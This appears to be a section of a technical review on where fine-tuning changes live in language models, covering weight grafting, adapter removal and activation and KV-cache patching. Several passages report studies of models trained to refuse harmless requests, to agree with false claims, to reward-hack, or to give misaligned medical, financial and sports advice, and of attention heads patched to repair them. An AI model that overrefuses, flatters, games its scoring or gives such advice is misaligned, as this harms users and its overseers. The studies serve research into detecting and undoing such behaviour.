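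Differences in side effects can be informative even when the target scores are equal. Suppose that another part of the two-weight model also uses the first layer's output, which should stay at 2. Training b alone leaves it at 2, training both weights raises it to 2.449, and training a alone raises it to 3. The three models still give the same output on the main task, but the side effect shows which of them changed the first layer and that this layer serves a second purpose.

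In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) edited single facts in GPT-J by training either the keys or the values of the feed-forward layers. Both methods succeeded on 100% of the edited facts and about 98% of rephrased prompts, but their side effects differed. On facts that should have stayed the same, the model scored 28.9 after training the keys and 6.0 after training the values. In GPT-2 XL, however, training the values did slightly better on this measure (68.3 compared with 66.2). The side effects depend on the model, and perhaps on the learning rate, which was the same for keys and values.

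Methods with similar outcomes can also differ in how easily their changes are undone. In the 1-billion-weight LACUNA model, an unlearning method called SimNPO, which can change any weight, suppressed invented people's email addresses nearly as well as a method restricted to the weights that held them. Boglioni and colleagues scored how well each method's changes picked out those weights, with 0.5 for chance. SimNPO scored 0.515 and the restricted method 0.915. They then trained the models briefly on other people's details and asked again for the suppressed addresses. The restricted method leaked the fewest, which suggests that SimNPO had partly hidden the addresses without erasing them.

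This result is consistent with the ties that Lee, Hwang and colleagues found, because they did not test whether the forgotten facts came back. But the two methods also used different loss functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which slice was trained. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the restricted method did.

Comparisons of side effects need random slices as a control, just as edits do. Before their main experiment, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested three published methods for choosing which feed-forward value vectors to train during unlearning. On the balance between forgetting and retention, the three methods scored 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama-3.1-8B, and random vectors scored 0.529. In OLMo2-7B, the methods scored 0.508 to 0.542, and random vectors scored 0.582. Without the random vectors, readers might have taken the best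 method's score in each model as evidence of where the facts were stored.

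## Transplanting and removing trained weights

Slice training cannot show how a learned behaviour is distributed across a model's weights when they all train together. To study that, researchers take a fine-tuned model and either copy some of its trained weights into the base model or reset them to their values from before fine-tuning. Copying tests whether those weights are enough to produce the behaviour in the base model (transplant sufficiency), and resetting tests whether the fine-tuned model needs them to produce it (necessity).

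### Grafting a few thousand weights

Weight grafting mixes the fine-tuned model and the base model with a mask:

θ_graft = m ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_base

The mask m is 1 for each weight taken from the fine-tuned model and 0 for each weight taken from the base model. Freezing uses the same kind of mask but applies it during training, so the selected weights adjust to the frozen ones around them. Grafting applies the mask after training, when the selected weights have already adjusted to other fine-tuned weights that the graft replaces with base weights.

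In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues looked for very small grafts that carry a skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks. For each task, they started with a mask selecting the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the mask with 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce the grafted model's errors.

In the main runs, grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. GPT-2 needed 0.05%. On SST-2 film reviews, the fine-tuned model scored 92.3% and the graft 92.4%. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a passage answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the graft 84.7%. Guessing gives about 50% on QNLI, so the graft kept 91% of the accuracy above chance.

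Part of this success may come from the search itself. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to graft takes about 125,000 bits, so the search could fit the task through its choice of weights. Grafting the 8,500 weights that had moved most, without a search, worked much worse.

Whether a skill is stored in a small set of weights also depends partly on the optimiser. These models were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW instead, they found no small grafts that worked well on single tasks. When they added a penalty on the total change in the weights, they found small grafts that worked again.

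Grafting and slice training can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weights. With BitFit, which trains only the biases, RoBERTa-base reached 87.8% on QNLI, almost the same as with full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues transplanted only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model into the base model, the grafted model performed poorly. A model can learn the task through its biases when only they are trained, but full fine-tuning makes little use of them.

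The successful grafts consisted mostly of value projections, first feed-forward matrices and normalisation weights, but this does not show that any one kind would work without the others. *Localize-and-Stitch*, by He, Hu and colleagues, later used a similar search to merge models, finding regions of about 1% of the weights in each fine-tuned model and combining only those.

### Grafting whole blocks

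Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, transplanted whole blocks instead of scattered weights. They used six sets of models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set had a base model, a version trained for reasoning and a version trained to follow instructions. To choose the blocks, they measured the similarity between activations at different points in a model and summarised these similarities as one coordinate per layer. They selected a run of neighbouring layers where reasoning training had shifted the coordinate most, then copied these blocks, 15% to 35% of the total, from the reasoning model into the instruction-following one.

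Grafting the chosen blocks, without further training, raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on 87 problems from MATH and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. Grafts of equal width that did not overlap the chosen blocks lowered accuracy on average. With those grafts, the receiving model still solved 82.2% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 91.9% with the chosen blocks. Even with the chosen blocks, two of the six models lost accuracy on AIME 2024.

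Lee, Yu and colleagues would not have found these blocks by looking at the size of the weight changes, because across layers it had almost no correlation with the shift they used to select the blocks (median −0.014).

They also followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through its reasoning training and grafted the same seven layers from successive stages into the base model. On the MATH problems, grafts from steps 12,000 and 20,000 gained 11.5 and 14.6 points, but those from the last two stages gained only 6.9 and 8.0. This may be because the layers had by then adapted to changes elsewhere in the trained model, so they fitted the base model less well. A small gain may therefore be due more to the absence of those other changes than to a lack of relevant learning in the grafted layers.

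### Different weights at different tokens

These grafts use the same mixture of weights for an entire text. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the mixture change from token to token. For weight matrix c at token position t, the model uses

θ_c(t) = θ_c^ft if m_c(t) = 1, and θ_c^base if m_c(t) = 0

The program processes one token at a time. At each position it loads the chosen mixture, runs the model, and stores the resulting keys and values in the KV cache. Later tokens read the cache as usual, whichever weights produced it. The method therefore changes the computation at a position without erasing the information already there, whereas replacing an activation would overwrite it.

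Nief and colleagues tested four small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. They made up 1,000 films, each with two real actors, a character, a city, a year and other details, and wrote ten short texts or questions about each film. A second dataset used invented actors, and a third used real films with the wrong actors. After fine-tuning the models, they gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the five most likely tokens.

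The fine-tuned weights were needed only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt. Using them at just these two places nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere else gave an accuracy near zero in all four models. In one such case, GPT-2 XL's most likely continuations were "her" and common first names, so it still predicted a reference to a person but did not identify which one.

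Nief and colleagues explain this with two routes to the fact, which they call enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the model adds information about the co-star to the residual stream while it reads the first actor's name, and ordinary components pass this on to the answer. In recall, the model reads the name without adding that information and retrieves the co-star at the last token. In some models and sentences, one route was enough. The recall route was stronger in Gemma and Llama. GPT-2 XL depended much less on fine-tuned weights at the last token than the other three models did.

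The two-place result held when the last token was no longer part of the phrase "starred in a movie with", so the position seems to matter more than the particular word. It also held for Gemma after fine-tuning on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five paraphrases of each, although each route alone was weaker. Gentler fine-tuning with ordinary text mixed in gave a similar pattern, again with each route weaker on its own.

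Counting an answer as correct if it is among the five most likely tokens makes a single route look stronger than it would in normal use. In one example with fine-tuned weights only at the last token, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 90% and the correct answer, "Uta", 0.8%. This still counted as a success because "Uta" ranked fifth. When Nief and colleagues counted only the most likely token, the overall pattern stayed the same but the single routes did worse.

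### Which matrices recall the fact

Nief and colleagues separated knowledge of a fact from knowledge of the task to find out which matrices matter at the last token. They relied on the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" does not learn "B starred with A". They trained a task model on each pair of actors in a single order, and a relation model on both orders. When tested on the order missing from its training, the task model gave the right kind of answer but not the correct one.

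They then moved matrices from the relation model into the task model at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama, moving the feed-forward layers with only the attention output projections worked nearly as well as moving them with all the attention matrices. Matrices from the last quarter of the network were enough to produce most of the effect. Without the output projections, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

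Another test used a hybrid built on the original pretrained model. At the last token, in the upper half of the network, the hybrid took its output projections and feed-forward layers from the relation model and its query, key and value projections from the task model. This restored much of the accuracy, provided that the hybrid also used the task model's attention matrices at the tokens of the first actor's name. The attention layers needed training on the form of the task, but their query, key and value projections did not need training on the specific fact.

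Grafting at the last token gave the output projection much more influence than the value projection, so the experiment does not show that value projections cannot hold such facts. The grafted W_V changes only that token's value. The values at the actor's name were already cached, having been computed with the weights in use at that earlier position, but the grafted W_O acts on everything the last token attends to. Value-only training would also change the values at the actor's name, so it could use the enrichment route.

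### Removing adapters that sit only on attention

LoRA makes removal easy, because an experimenter can switch off any adapter and leave the base weights in place. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value projections of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then intervened on one component at a time and measured

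S_c = |p_LoRA(t*) − p_c(t*)|

Here t* is the adapted model's most likely token, p_LoRA(t*) is its probability in that model, and p_c(t*) is its probability after the intervention on component c. The researchers call the method path patching.

The feed-forward layers accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and the attention layers for 41.6%, although training changed no feed-forward weights. As in the freezing experiments, a frozen layer's output changes when its input does, and here the attention adapters change the input. Blocking the change in a feed-forward layer's output removes part of the new behaviour, so the layer mediates the behavioural change even though its weights store none of it.

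However, the 58.4% figure is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the feed-forward share was already between 56% and 60% in a model without any adapters, on the three datasets with published figures. The score mainly measures how much a prediction depends on a component, including what the component did before fine-tuning. It also uses the absolute difference, so it doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, and it is calculated for the token the model ranks highest, whether or not that token is right.

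A second experiment measures the effect of the adapters more directly. Zuo, Huang and Wang recorded each layer's output with all adapters switched off, then inserted one of these outputs into the adapted model. This removes only what fine-tuning changed in that output. The feed-forward share was now 62% to 64%, 4 to 6 points above the figures without adapters. That comparison is hard to interpret because inserting an output recorded without adapters into a model without adapters changes nothing, so the reference figures must come from a different kind of intervention. The 62% to 64% is still good evidence that frozen feed-forward layers carry much of the change.

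Switching off the adapters tests the trained weights more directly. Removing the value adapters accounted for about 46% of the attention effect, and removing the query or key adapters for about 27% each. The ranking was the same on all four datasets. This fits the evidence that value projections often learn faster, but the adapters were trained together, so the result does not imply that training only the value adapters would achieve 46% of the effect.

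### Removing adapters from a reasoning model

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Rank-1 adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. Ward and colleagues then switched off either all the attention adapters or all the feed-forward adapters. The table shows percentage accuracies on AIME, MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions).

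| Benchmark | Before training | All adapters | Without attention adapters | Without feed-forward adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, removing the feed-forward adapters did far more damage than removing the attention adapters. On MATH500, removing the feed-forward adapters eliminated 87% of the gain, compared with 13% for the attention adapters. On AIME, the model solved 4 problems without the feed-forward adapters and 11 without the attention adapters, though these scores are noisy because the benchmark has only 30 problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the two versions differ by two questions.

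Adapter size may explain part of the gap. In this model, the feed-forward adapters have three times as many weights as the attention adapters, because the feed-forward matrices are much wider.

Since these are the only two groups of adapters, removing one group is the same as transplanting the other into the base model. On MATH500, the gains from the two transplants add up to the full gain, so the groups appear to work almost independently. On GPQA-Diamond, they add up to only 45% of the full gain, so more than half of the improvement needs both groups. On AIME, the attention adapters lowered the base model's score when transplanted alone, although they helped in combination with the other group.

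### Which directions of an adapter matter

An adapter's output can be divided more finely than by matrix. The columns of B in the product BA are the directions in which the adapter writes. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, B splits into a part along those vectors and a remainder:

B = UUᵀB + (I − UUᵀ)B

In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) used this split to test which directions carry a learned skill. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, then kept only one part of B and tested each model again without retraining. They took the learned directions from an adapter at the end of a warm-up phase. As controls, they used random directions and the main directions of the base model's activations.

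| Choice of U | Qwen, part along U | Qwen, remainder | Llama, part along U | Llama, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 53.1 | 29.3 | 60.9 | 47.1 |
| Random directions | 31.3 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 63.3 |
| Directions of base activations | 31.1 | 61.1 | 50.8 | 63.9 |

Qwen scored 32.4% before training and 61.3% with the whole adapter, and Llama scored 48.4% and 61.9%. The part of the adapter along the learned directions kept most of the gain, and the remainder kept none.

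The controls are weaker than they look because the random directions contained only 0.6% of the update in Qwen, measured by squared size, while the learned directions contained 95.9%. A part that small would probably have little effect whatever its direction. A fairer control would have kept as much of the update as the learned directions did.

The other 4.1% of the update in Qwen produced no gain on its own, but deleting it reduced the gain by 8.2 points, or 28%. A small part of an update can therefore matter a good deal when combined with the rest. In Llama, deleting the corresponding 4.8% reduced the gain by only 1 point.

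Sato and colleagues also removed single directions. In Qwen, removing one direction from a query adapter in a late layer lowered the GSM8K score by 14.3 points. In Llama, removing the most important direction lowered it by only 0.8 points. Sato and colleagues describe the important directions as concentrated in late query, output and W_down matrices, but they put adapters only on those three kinds of matrix, in four layers, so the experiment could not have found an important direction in a value projection or an early layer.

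### When removal and slice training disagree

Ward and colleagues tested mathematics after removing parts of the trained weights, so their results don't show whether a model could improve at mathematics without changes to its feed-forward layers. When those layers are frozen from the start, the attention weights can learn to do more. In the Qwen3-8B experiment described earlier, attention-only adapters improved mathematics about as much as adapters on every matrix. Ward and colleagues did not train attention-only adapters, so the size of this effect in their model is unknown.

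The model with two weights shows how a part can end up doing little although it could have done everything. With a squared error, the gradient for the weight a is

∂L/∂a = 2(output − target) · ∂output/∂a

At the start, the output is 4 and the target is 6, so the error is −2. Suppose *b* learns much faster than *a* and soon brings the output to 5.9. The error is then −0.1, and the learning signal for *a* has shrunk by a factor of about 14, after allowing for the larger *b*. Training ends with *a* almost unchanged, so resetting it barely changes the output, even though training *a* alone would also have brought the output to 6.

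The biases in RoBERTa are a real example of this. The same may apply to facts. In Gemma and Llama, the output projections and late feed-forward layers carried the co-star's name, but Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B learned nearly all the updated facts with attention adapters alone. These studies used different models and facts, so they don't test this directly, but both results can be true of the same model.

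Training cannot work around some restrictions, even when they are imposed from the start. Sato and colleagues also trained adapters that could write only in a fixed set of random directions, with about as many trainable weights as the ordinary adapter. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 32.4%, the same as without training, and Llama gained less than 2 points. Random 1% subsets of all the weights did far better in other experiments, perhaps because they reached every layer. Adapters confined to a few late layers give the network little chance to turn an arbitrary direction into a useful one.

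Removal tests can still help to choose which blocks to train. Zuo, Huang and Wang set the output of each attention and feed-forward layer in a base model to zero, ranked the blocks by the effect on its predictions, and trained adapters only in the highest-ranked ones. In a 36-block model trained on Chinese instructions, 12 blocks chosen this way gave a perplexity of 12.3 (lower is better), compared with 16.4 for 12 random blocks, 14.1 for the first 12 and 15.0 for the last 12. But the first 4 blocks worked as well as the 4 highest-ranked, and the first 28 worked better than the 28 highest-ranked (6.55 compared with 6.97). Training all 36 gave 5.75.

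## Swapping activations between the base model and the fine-tuned model

In activation patching, an experimenter runs two versions of a model on the same text and replaces an intermediate result, called an activation, in one with the corresponding activation from the other. The receiving model then finishes the computation with its own weights. Causal tracing is similar but uses two runs of one model on different inputs. When the two versions are a base model and its fine-tuned version, any difference between their activations on the same input comes from fine-tuning.

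As with weights, copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model tests whether the changes are enough to produce a behaviour, and copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on them. An early study of this kind, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), examined how Llama-7B keeps track of facts such as which box holds which object. The base model and its fine-tuned variants did this mainly with the same components, and fine-tuning had improved one part of the mechanism.

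### What a patch overwrites

Grafting weights changes how part of the network computes but not the input it receives. Patching an activation replaces the result of that computation, including the effect of everything upstream. The two-weight model from earlier shows the difference. Before training, its first layer outputs 2 and its final output is 4, while the target is 6. The table shows the final output after swapping the first layer's output between the base model and each trained model.

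| What training changed | Fine-tuned activation in the base model | Base activation in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| a only | 6 | 4 |
| b only | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Swapping the second layer's output instead would transfer the whole behaviour in all three cases, even where training changed only the first layer. A successful patch therefore shows that the behaviour passes through the patched point, but the responsible weights may be anywhere before it.

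In a transformer, replacing the residual stream at every position between two blocks has the same effect as joining one model's early blocks to the other's late blocks. At such a cut, patching activations and transplanting whole blocks are the same experiment. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations of early and late blocks. Let Y(E, L) be the score of the fine-tuned model's preferred next token minus that of the base model's, with early blocks from model E and late blocks from model L. The measure of interest is

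C = [Y(ft, ft) − Y(ft, base)] − [Y(base, ft) − Y(base, base)]

If C is zero, the fine-tuned late blocks have the same effect whether they follow the base model's early blocks or the fine-tuned model's. If C is positive, they work better after the fine-tuned model's early blocks.

The late blocks of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, worked well even without OpenMath2's early blocks. On mathematics prompts, they raised the score difference by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early blocks and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, C ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for Tulu Final, a model trained to follow instructions.

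Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses, with answers in plain text, JSON or XML, or spelled backwards. One model in each pair learned from ordinary instructions and the other from meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". Both used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. But C was higher in the models trained on codes, by an average of 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher for all three seeds of each. This is possibly because the early blocks have to learn what a new code means, whereas they can already process the ordinary instruction. Models trained from the same base model to behave the same way can therefore divide the computation between their layers differently.

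### Patching the KV cache

A cut between layers does not distinguish how a model reads a prompt from how it writes an answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, separated these by swapping the KV cache, the only route by which earlier tokens influence later ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained to follow instructions. For each of 12 tasks, they fine-tuned each model with rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers, then patched in both directions. They tested three levels of coverage:

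- every prompt token except the last
- the whole prompt
- the whole prompt and the answer so far

The prompt here includes the system prompt (general instructions that come before the user's message) and the template tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In Qwen3.5, 24 of the 32 attention layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size running state instead of storing separate keys and values, so the researchers swapped that state.

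Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, with 20 sampled answers per prompt. The tasks fell into three groups with mostly different results.

| Group | What the models learned | Fine-tuned cache in the base model | Base cache in the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | To answer in German, write only in lower case, refuse harmless requests, or reason step by step when told to give only a number | Behaviour mostly appears | Behaviour mostly disappears |
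| Dispositions | Emergent misalignment from bad medical, financial or sports advice, or agreement with false claims | Behaviour appears to a substantial degree if the cache covers the whole prompt | Behaviour mostly disappears |
| Capabilities | To extract JSON records, parse sentences into labelled trees, or transcribe Georgian or Hungarian pronunciation | Little or no effect, except partly for pronunciation | Behaviour mostly survives |

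After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the base model never did. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate.

Some results don't fit the groups. On Qwen2.5, the base model wrote in lower case only about 48% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the base model's cache only partly removed this behaviour from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned Llama kept reasoning step by step with the base model's cache, but the base model already did this fairly often. Agreement with false claims depended more than the other behaviours on how much of the cache the researchers swapped.

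Of the capabilities, JSON extraction and sentence parsing got worse when the base model's cache covered the answer as well as the prompt. In the parsing task, 17% to 41% of the answers then became endless repetition. Some of that loss may come from a mismatch between the two models' activations rather than the removal of a learned skill. In other cases, the answers generally stayed coherent after patching.

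The difference between the groups makes sense if the cache works like an instruction. The base models can already write German or refuse a request, and prompting alone can produce all four conventions. The JSON task used field names and codes that appeared only in the training data, and the parsing task used 117 labels for intentions and 77 for details. A cache that only steers the base model towards a familiar way of answering would not supply these terms, which the model needs to produce as it writes. Loos and Eberle suggest that, for behaviours that move with the cache, fine-tuning acts like learned steering.

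### A few tokens carry most of the effect

Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time. After swapping the first k positions, they measured how far the model's predictions for the answer tokens differed from those of the base model (D_base) and the fine-tuned model (D_ft). They then calculated

s(k) = D_base / (D_ft + D_base)

The score is 0 when the predictions match the base model's and 1 when they match the fine-tuned model's. It compares probabilities on a fixed answer, so it does not directly measure how often the behaviour appears when the model writes freely.

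In Qwen2.5, the score for several behaviours jumped at template tokens and at "Qwen" and the comma after it in the system prompt. The user's question usually added little. The template tokens between the question and the answer added more, especially the last one, and the effect was largest for the dispositions. This explains why including the last prompt token mattered so much for them.

Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests. For its conventions and dispositions, using the fine-tuned model's cache only up to the end of the question gave scores between 0.02 and 0.17. Nearly all of the shift came at the last few template tokens, which follow the question.

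The influential tokens are the same in every training example, so training can reliably influence every answer by changing the keys and values at these tokens. This could also help explain why narrow training affects answers to unrelated questions, since the same tokens surround those questions.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a related pattern from patching, which here meant replacing a fine-tuned model's residual stream at a single layer with the base model's. In models that had learned to mention goblins only in narrow contexts, patching the tokens before the user's message substantially reduced the habit, while patching those after the message had little effect. The opposite was true in a model that mentioned goblins across many contexts. For reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, patching the later tokens had the larger effect in most models.

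In larger models, a cache can carry over a way of responding, but it does not always do so. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave models a list of records and asked for the value for a given key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion weights, usually repeated the question instead of answering and scored 0%. When it received the cache that the post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash had computed for the records and instructions, it scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens. The base model still processed the question and produced the answer with its own weights, so it must already have been able to look up a value.

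In a pair of Qwen3-30B models, the older version also scored 0%, because it started to reason aloud and reached its eight-token limit before answering. On lists of about 500 tokens, the newer version scored 80% with the older version's cache, compared with 88% with its own. The habit of reasoning aloud mostly didn't transfer with the cache, possibly because the swapped cache stopped before the question and so left out the last template tokens.

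### Learning rate and full fine-tuning

Whether a fine-tuned model relies on its own cache depends strongly on how it was trained. For the German task on Qwen2.5, Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate and swapped the two models' cache entries for every prompt token except the last. With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model answered in German 78% to 97% of the time at every LoRA learning rate in the main comparison. But with the base model's cache, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German if it had been trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ or lower. At 10⁻⁴ it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at 2 × 10⁻⁴ it did so 86% of the time.

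Full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA trained at about eight times the learning rate. With the base model's cache, roughly 60% of answers were still in German at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and 97% were at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Training only the matrices that LoRA had adapted, without a limit on rank, gave almost the same curve. The shift therefore came from removing the rank limit, not from training more of the model.

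At the highest learning rate for full fine-tuning, the result of the swap in the other direction also changed. When given the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model answered in German only 21% of the time, although the fine-tuned model itself nearly always did. By the logic of these tests, the behaviour had moved from the cache to the weights used during generation, even though the task and the model were the same. Similarly, in the two-weight example, changing the learning rates changed which weight seemed to hold the behaviour.

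The capabilities changed less. Even at a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the fine-tuned cache never made the base model extract JSON records or parse sentences correctly.

### Training a skill into the cache or out of it

The results for capabilities show what ordinary fine-tuning writes into the cache, but not what a cache can hold. Two studies of how to run several fine-tuned models efficiently show this difference. Each split the model into two copies and trained only one. *SUN* (Woo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained the copy that reads the prompt and writes its cache, while a frozen base model generated the answer. *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained the copy that generates the answer, while a frozen base model read the prompt. Both used the same training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and on the programming problems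 in HumanEval.

| What they trained | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.9 | 36.6 |
| One model for both jobs | 71.3 | 48.2 |
| Only the copy that reads the prompt | 70.6 | 49.4 |
| Only the copy that generates the answer | 71.4 | 48.8 |

The three trained setups differ by less than a point on GSM8K, well within the test's sampling error. One setup's improvement comes entirely from the prompt's cache, and another's comes entirely from the weights that generate the answer. A cache test would classify the same mathematical skill in opposite ways only because the researchers had trained different copies.

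Woo and colleagues also gave the base model the prompt cache from an ordinary fine-tuned model. It reached 51.2% accuracy on GSM8K, recovering 56% of the gain from fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come from learning how to lay out a solution, since the base model had not been trained to follow instructions. Still, the cache carried much of the GSM8K skill and almost none of the JSON skill, so a result for one capability may not hold for others.

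*ICaRus* (2026) freezes everything that computes keys and values, for both the prompt and the answer, rather than only the copy that reads the prompt. It trains only the part that predicts tokens from those keys and values. The cache is therefore identical before and after training, so swapping it has no effect. In a comparison by Woo and colleagues, this method still averaged 59.1% on two mathematics tests with Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 60.6% for full fine-tuning.

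### What the cache test must show after value-only training

Value-only training is the opposite case, and here the result of a complete cache swap is deduced from the attention formula, not found by experiment. The deduction assumes standard attention, as in Llama, and training that changes only the value projections. It also assumes that the base model receives the fine-tuned model's keys and values at every position, including the token it is currently processing.

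1. Both models turn the current token into the same vector, because training has not changed the embeddings.
2. In the first block, both compute the same query, because W_Q is the same. The keys are also the same, so the attention weights match. The values come from the fine-tuned model, and W_O is the same, so the attention layer's output matches too.
3. The feed-forward layer has the same weights and now receives the same input, so it adds the same result. Both models enter the second block with the same residual stream.
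4. The same argument applies to every later block. After the last one, both models give every possible next token the same score.

The base model therefore behaves exactly like the fine-tuned model, regardless of what the fine-tuned model learned. Swapping in the opposite direction makes the fine-tuned model behave like the base model again. The proof also holds when training changes both keys and values, because the swap replaces both.

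Loos and Eberle did not swap the keys and values of the current token. The receiving model computed those itself, and the researchers replaced them only before it processed the following token. With their procedure, the first block's output for one head at position i would still lack

a_ii W_O ΔW_V x_i

which is the value update's effect through the token's attention to itself. If a head gives the current token 1% of its attention, the missing part is small at first, but later layers can enlarge it. Their widest swap should therefore transfer most of a value-only behaviour in many cases, but the proof guarantees complete transfer only if the swap includes the current token.

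If value-only training could teach a model the JSON task, a complete swap would transfer the skill in full, and the skill would count as being stored in the cache. Loos and Eberle found the same skill in the weights after training all linear layers. If training changed only the last block's query projections, output projections and feed-forward layer, the cache would not change, because the model computes that block's keys and values before it uses any of those weights. A skill learned that way would count as entirely in the weights.

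The cache test is still useful for checking whether a particular fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on how it processed earlier tokens. But the choice of which slice to train can determine the result.

### Heads shared by three misaligned models

Researchers can also patch parts much smaller than the whole cache. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. All three had rank-32 adapters on the attention and feed-forward layers.

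For each model, the researchers used 50 pairs of good and bad answers to find a direction in the residual stream associated with misalignment. They then patched one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far each patch moved the residual stream in that direction at layer 23. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five were random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001.

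They next replaced the outputs of each model's own top five heads with the base model's outputs while the model wrote answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Each rate for the unpatched models and the top five heads comes from 16 answers to each of nine prompts.

| Training data | Misaligned, no patch | Misaligned, selected heads replaced | Misaligned, random heads replaced |
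|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads beat every random set, and replacing them did not make the answers less coherent. The random sets are a fairer control here than in the truthfulness experiment that Wang and Veitch criticised, because every head's replacement comes from the base model in the same way. However, the advantage in the medical model is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 20.2 points, and the nine prompts cover few situations.

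Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the misaligned models, this time measuring how strongly each model preferred fixed bad answers to good ones. Outputs from another model restored on average 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads, so the heads seem to do similar work in all three models. The medical model had written all the test answers, which may have favoured it.

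Replacing a head's output also removes changes that began in earlier layers, so the results do not show that training changed these particular heads. The three models also share a base model, so their different training may have used the same mechanism for producing misaligned answers, one the base model already had.

### Repairing a model with 17 heads

An exploratory forum post from August 2026 describes a similar repair in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to give bad medical advice. Its author started with 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward layers, kept the 200 that the adapter had changed most, and tested them one by one. The author then combined those that made the model prefer safe answers without lowering its score on science questions. The final set was 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

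Another language model, which did not know which condition had produced each answer, judged the replies to 36 new medical questions.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model with 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The selected heads moved the preference for safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for a random set of 17 heads or slices. But the post gives no result for random heads on the written answers, which are the main evidence for the repair. The selected heads also moved the score on the science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so part of their effect on the multiple-choice test may be unrelated to medical advice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a set of 14 components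 raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, while the base model gave 24. Each result comes from a single training run.

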